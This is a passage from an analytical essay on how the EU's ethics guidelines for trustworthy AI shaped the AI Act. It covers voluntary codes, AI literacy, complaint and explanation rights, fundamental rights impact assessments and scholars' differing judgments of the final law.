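Recital 165 and Article 95, both reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, cover codes of conduct. In the recital, legislators encourage providers of all AI systems, "high-risk or not", to apply elements of the Guidelines voluntarily. Article 95, which is part of the operative text, provides for two kinds of code. Under the first, providers of systems that are not high-risk adopt some or all of the high-risk requirements. The second is open to all systems and may include "applicable elements" of the EU's ethical guidelines, with "clear objectives and key performance indicators".

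The word "shall" in Article 95 binds the AI Office and the member states, which must encourage and facilitate the codes. No company has to write or join one. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, a single provider or deployer may draw up its own code, and involving civil society or academics is optional. The streaming service could therefore write a code for its recommender, choose its own indicators and assess its own results. Except for the indicators, this is close to what the group's assessment list offered in 2020.

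| | Committee, 2022 | Plenary, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Article 4a | Article 4a | Recital 27 |
| Duty on operators | "Shall respect" the principles | "Best efforts" | None |
| Systems that are not high-risk | Voluntary application | Several routes, but no new obligations | Voluntary codes under Article 95 |
| Standards bodies | Must treat the principles as objectives | Must do so, and the Commission must include them in its requests | "Encouraged" to consider them |
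| Accountability | Missing | Missing | Listed but not defined |

### How much weight does a recital carry?

In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson*, it added that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the articles.

Within those limits, recitals can affect the outcome of a case. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court had to decide whether a credit score counts as an automated "decision" under the GDPR when a lender relies heavily on it. The relevant article does not define the word, and the judges cited a recital to support reading it broadly.

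The same could happen with the AI Act. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not define exactly what counts as effective. A judge could rely on recital 7 to consult the Guidelines and conclude that an overseer who approves hundreds of scores an hour does not protect anyone's autonomy. Recital 7 may be more useful here than the longer recital 27, because it ties the Guidelines directly to the high-risk rules and does not describe the Guidelines as non-binding. Such cases are some way off, since the first high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

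The recitals have very little effect on the music recommender. A judge can use them to interpret an article, but no article requires fairness or oversight for such a system.

### The committee's call for a new expert group

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee also wanted the Commission to re-establish the expert group or create a similar body. In its proposed recital, the committee asked for equal numbers of experts from small firms and start-ups, large enterprises, academia, the "social partners" (employers' organisations and trade unions), and civil society. The new group would advise the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and meet the Board at least once a quarter.

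Equal numbers from each of the five categories would have partly addressed Access Now's complaint about industry's influence on the first group, although two of the categories were business and a third was partly business.

In the final Act, legislators created a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum for stakeholders instead of requiring the Commission to revive the group. The Council of the EU's presidency described the forum as a "balanced selection" from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia, and said it would advise the Commission and the Board. This is close to what the committee had asked for, but the presidency did not credit the committee or the old group with the idea.

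### AI literacy, the companion article that survived

Alongside Article 4a, the committee had proposed an Article 4b on AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The committee cited the digital divide as the reason for the article and did not attribute it to the expert group. Under the plenary version, the EU and member states would promote AI literacy across society, and providers and deployers would ensure their staff were sufficiently AI-literate.

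Negotiators kept the duty on companies in the trilogue, and it became Article 4 of the Act. Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) reproduces the original wording, which requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. The duty applied from 2 February 2025 to systems at every level of risk. The streaming service had no obligations under the general principles, but Article 4 required it to make sure that the people running its recommender understood the system.

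Parliament therefore did get a binding duty for all AI systems in Article 4, though its wording is much like "best efforts". So soft wording alone does not explain why Article 4a would have been so weak. Unlike Article 4a, Article 4 had no clause ruling out new obligations, and it required something a company can organise, such as a training course.

The 2026 omnibus has since weakened the AI literacy duty. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but, in the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in any individual. A firm that offers its staff a suitable course probably complies even if some learn little. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and were a particular burden on smaller ones.

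The omnibus also gives public authorities a larger role, as Parliament had wanted in 2023. The Commission and the member states must help companies meet the duty, the Commission must publish practical examples, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

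## What was lost, and how do assessments of the Act differ?

The Commission's 2021 proposal created no general duty on societal and environmental well-being, redress for people harmed by AI, or a say for those people in how companies design their systems, all of which the expert group had asked for. Parliament recovered part of each in the negotiations, along with a fundamental rights impact assessment that the group had recommended in 2019. Scholars have judged the outcome very differently, partly because some assessed the 2021 draft and others the final Act.

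### Societal and environmental well-being

The Commission came closest to the group's requirement on well-being in 2021, with a list of subjects for voluntary codes of conduct. The list included environmental sustainability, accessibility, stakeholder participation and diverse development teams.

In 2023 Parliament tried to regulate energy use directly. Its text would have required high-risk systems to be able to log their energy consumption, and providers of foundation models to work towards using less energy and producing less waste. Most of the energy provisions that remain in the final Act concern documentation. Providers of general-purpose AI models must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to the authorities on request. They need not publish it, and the Act sets no limit on consumption for the authorities to enforce.

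Parliament also wanted Article 1, which states the law's purpose, to protect democracy, the rule of law and the environment alongside fundamental rights. In November 2023 the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed treating democracy, the rule of law and "sustainability" as part of the rights in the EU Charter. The final Act does the same but replaces "sustainability" with "environmental protection".

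Smuha and Karen Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, dismiss Parliament's references to democracy and the rule of law as "little more than rhetorical flourishes". Both knew the expert group from the inside, Yeung as a member. The risk management rules in Article 9 support their view, since providers must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights but not for risks to democracy or the environment as such. Elections are a partial exception. The group had mentioned them explicitly, and the Act now classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, at Parliament's insistence.

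### Accountability and redress

The group's idea of accountability included redress for people who suffer unjust harm, but the 2021 proposal contained penalties for companies and no rights for individuals. Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues pointed out in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021) that the people the law was meant to protect "do not feature in the Proposal at all". The proposal gave them no right to go to court over a breach or complain to a regulator, although the GDPR provides both. The Commission mentioned "effective redress" in a recital, but only as a reason for classifying certain police systems as high-risk, and that classification gives nobody a remedy.

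Parliament added a right to complain, a right to an explanation and a right to take a supervisory authority to court. The first two are in the final Act:

- Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority.
- Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can make exceptions.

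Both rights are weaker than they look. Under the GDPR, the authority has to investigate a complaint and tell the complainant the outcome, whereas Article 85 only obliges authorities to take complaints into account in market surveillance. An explanation may help a rejected job applicant build a case, but the case will usually rest on another law, such as the ban on discrimination.

In 2021 Smuha and colleagues hoped that separate liability rules would fill part of the gap. The Commission proposed such rules in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw them. Consumers have one other route, because legislators added the Act to the list of EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions.

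### Diversity and participation

Accessibility and checks for bias in data became legal duties, but consulting the people affected did not. Smuha and colleagues had suggested a modest duty similar to one in the GDPR, which requires organisations assessing a risky project to seek, "where appropriate", the views of the people whose data they use. AI providers could do the same when deciding which risks are acceptable. Legislators did not take up the idea, and the final Act mentions participation and diverse development teams only as possible subjects for voluntary codes.

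Employers must inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Parliament had wanted employers to consult the representatives to try to reach an agreement.

The Act's advisory forum gives stakeholders a say in policy, but not in the design of any particular system. In theory, stakeholders can also help write the harmonised standards, but according to Smuha and Yeung, this takes a great deal of time and money, and most NGOs have no experience of it. These obstacles matter because providers will rely heavily on the standards.

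### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A fundamental rights impact assessment examines whose rights a system might harm, and how, before anyone puts it into use. The Guidelines place it under human agency and oversight. In June 2019 the group went further and said that following the Guidelines should be mandatory in the public sector. It also wanted the Commission to consider a compulsory assessment for companies that would cover the effect on fundamental rights.

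Smuha and Yeung recall that most respondents to the pilot of the group's assessment list were "mystified" that they should consider fundamental rights at all.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position of December 2022 included an impact assessment. Parliament added one in 2023 as Article 29a. It applied to nearly all deployers of high-risk systems, public and private, and covered harm to marginalised groups and the environment. Deployers other than small firms would have had to notify the authorities and stakeholders, involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, and allow six weeks for responses. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. This requirement closely resembles the expert group's rule for cases with no ethically acceptable trade-off, which makes a link to the group plausible.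 The link is undocumented, however, and the presidency described the assessment only as Parliament's addition.

In its note of November 2023, the presidency of the Council of the EU asked member states whether they would accept a "light version". It proposed four changes:

- Only public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest would have to carry out an assessment.
- They could leave out anything that another legal duty already covered, such as a data protection impact assessment.
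- They would check that the provider had met its own duties, and then examine only the risks that remained.
- Instead of a six-week consultation, they would send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form.

The presidency also called the assessment "closely linked" to the prohibitions and the exceptions for law enforcement. This suggests that Parliament would get its assessment in exchange for accepting fewer bans, though the presidency did not say so.

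Article 27 of the final Act largely follows the light version but also covers deployers that use AI to check creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A town council that screens CVs with a high-risk tool must assess the effect on applicants' rights, while a private employer with the same tool usually need not. Deployers must describe the people affected, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The final text drops the rule about refraining from use and keeps consultation only in a recital, which says that deployers could involve stakeholders where appropriate.

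Smuha and Yeung expect the task to become "a formalistic box-ticking exercise", because the AI Office will supply a questionnaire and an automated tool to simplify it. They may be right, but their account of the pilot suggests that many organisations would not know how to begin without a form. The duty does not apply yet, so there is no evidence either way.

### Does the Act continue the Guidelines?

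On the most favourable reading, the Act turned the group's ethics into law. Grozdanovski's *The ontological congruency in the EU's data protection and data processing legislation* examines the draft and describes the EU's approach as "ethics-first-law-second". On this account, the EU chose human dignity as its basic value, the group divided it into four ethical principles, and the Commission then "converted" the values into specific duties. This fits human oversight and data governance well, but not well-being or participation, which had reached the draft only as subjects for voluntary codes.

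Göksal, Solarte Vasquez and Chochia (2024), in *The EU AI Act's Alignment within the European Union's Regulatory Framework*, counted how often terms from the Guidelines and the White Paper appeared in the articles of the final draft. Terms for robustness and safety appeared 101 times and terms for transparency 93 times, but terms for society and the environment appeared only 5 times and those for diversity and non-discrimination twice. "Human autonomy" did not appear at all. They called the Act's focus on trustworthy AI "suboptimal" because it concentrated on a few of the group's requirements.

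Word counts are a crude measure of legal protection. Human agency and oversight scored 9, even though the Act has a detailed article on oversight. Accountability scored 76, largely because the count included terms such as "risk" and "conformity assessment", which have little to do with redress. The low scores for well-being and diversity are more convincing because they match what the articles require.

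### How far does the final Act answer its early critics?

Smuha, Yeung and colleagues started from the requirement that trustworthy AI be lawful, which the Guidelines had left aside. They argued that obeying existing laws is not enough. The law itself must protect fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, which in practice means assigning responsibility for harm, enforcing the rules effectively and letting the public take part. They welcomed the proposal's binding rules, prohibitions and public database, but concluded that it failed on all three counts.

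The final Act meets some of their objections:

| Objection to the 2021 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|
| People cannot complain to a regulator | Article 85 lets them |
| People have no individual right to redress | They can get an explanation, but the Act gives no right to compensation |
| The ban on social scoring covers only public authorities | It also covers private companies |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are not automatically high-risk | Some uses are banned, and most others are high-risk |
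| Providers decide which remaining risks are acceptable | Unchanged |
| Most providers of stand-alone systems check their own compliance | Unchanged |

The additions help people after a system has affected them, but before that point the provider still makes most of the important judgments. This is why Smuha and Yeung still find it hard to see much more in the final Act than "motherhood and apple pie", meaning fine principles that nobody opposes. They argue that authorities will usually step in only once they suspect a problem, and that the engineers who dominate standards bodies know little about human rights law. They also doubt that a fundamental right can be reduced to a measurable technical standard.

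They draw their evidence from product safety. One study they cite found that, over two years, recalls of unsafe toys were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, where an independent body must test them. The comparison is suggestive, but the number of recalls also depends on how actively the authorities look for unsafe toys.

Their other example is the French company PIP, which sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. An independent German body had certified the implants after auditing the company's quality management system, without having to inspect the implants. The case is a good argument against relying on paperwork, but it also shows that outside certification would not be enough.

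Smuha and Yeung expected the first evidence of how well the Act works at the end of 2026, but the omnibus has since pushed that back.

### Is trustworthiness the same as acceptable risk?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) object that the Commission treated "trustworthy" as meaning "acceptably risky". In the 2021 draft, the Commission prohibited AI practices with "unacceptable" risks and allowed high-risk systems if the provider judged the remaining risks "acceptable". It also presented the assessment before sale as a way to ensure trustworthiness.

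They see two main problems with this. First, experts, mostly the developers' own, decide what is acceptable, while the citizens who are supposed to trust the system have no defined role. Second, trustworthiness has to be maintained over time through checks, communication and accountability, so nobody can settle it before a system goes on sale.

Unlike Smuha and colleagues, Laux and colleagues partly blame the expert group. The Commission's White Paper did not use the idea of acceptable risk, but the group's earlier Guidelines did, referring to preventing "unacceptable harm" and to ethically acceptable trade-offs. Laux and colleagues are right about the wording, though the group also wanted developers to consult the people affected and document their reasoning. The Commission kept the test of acceptability but made consultation optional, which left providers with far more discretion.

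The final Act addresses this criticism only in part. Providers still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but people affected by AI now have some rights of their own. Public bodies must also carry out impact assessments, which matters because Laux and colleagues were writing about the public sector.

Their point about time was too strong even for the draft, which already required providers to monitor systems after sale. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, explains how this works in the final Act. Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients, and the provider retrains it every night during an outbreak. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the provider and the doctors may disagree about whether it is still the same system. Ferrario suggests settling such disputes by tracking commitments on matters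 such as accuracy, fairness and transparency, and calls for standardised reports on them. The Act therefore treats compliance as something to maintain, but lacks a precise way to measure it.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more sympathetic account of the same link between risk and trust. Most people cannot examine an AI system themselves, so they need a shortcut such as the CE mark, which indicates that the provider has certified the system and that regulators oversee the process. This is a reasonable defence of using risk as a stand-in for trustworthiness if the certification is reliable, which Smuha and Yeung doubt.

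### What are ethics guidelines for?

Readers can settle some of these disagreements by checking the Act's articles. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on what the Act says, because they concern the purpose of ethics guidelines.

Grozdanovski treats the Guidelines as a first draft of the law, and on that view the Act should be judged by how much of them became binding. Smuha and Yeung describe a less ambitious beginning, in which the Guidelines were an alternative to legislation. By their account, the Commission did not want new AI laws in 2018, partly because the GDPR had only just taken effect and it would have been awkward to call it outdated. Industry was also publishing its own ethics codes and warning that regulation would stifle innovation.

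Guidelines can also supplement the law. Jakob Mökander and colleagues, in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, saw the voluntary codes in the 2021 draft as an opportunity for "ethics-based" audits of systems that are not high-risk. They wanted legislators to turn vague concepts into criteria that auditors could verify. Voluntary audits are a sensible use for the parts of the Guidelines that are hard to enforce, but they depend on companies choosing to take part.

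Loriga (2026), in *The ethics of regulation*, doubts that ethics codes alone will change how companies behave. There are so many codes that a company can choose the one that best fits what it already does. Loriga also cites research in which reading ethics guidelines had no significant influence on software developers' decisions. Loriga wants an enforceable social contract for AI, drawing on Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century philosopher who argued that people need a common power to keep the peace. Loriga considers the Act a start, but thinks it puts technical compliance ahead of public trust and needs more participation and clearer enforcement.

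The research on developers is a serious problem for the voluntary codes in Article 95. It matters much less for the Guidelines' role as a source for legislators, because a provider must comply with Article 14 on human oversight whether or not its developers have read the Guidelines.
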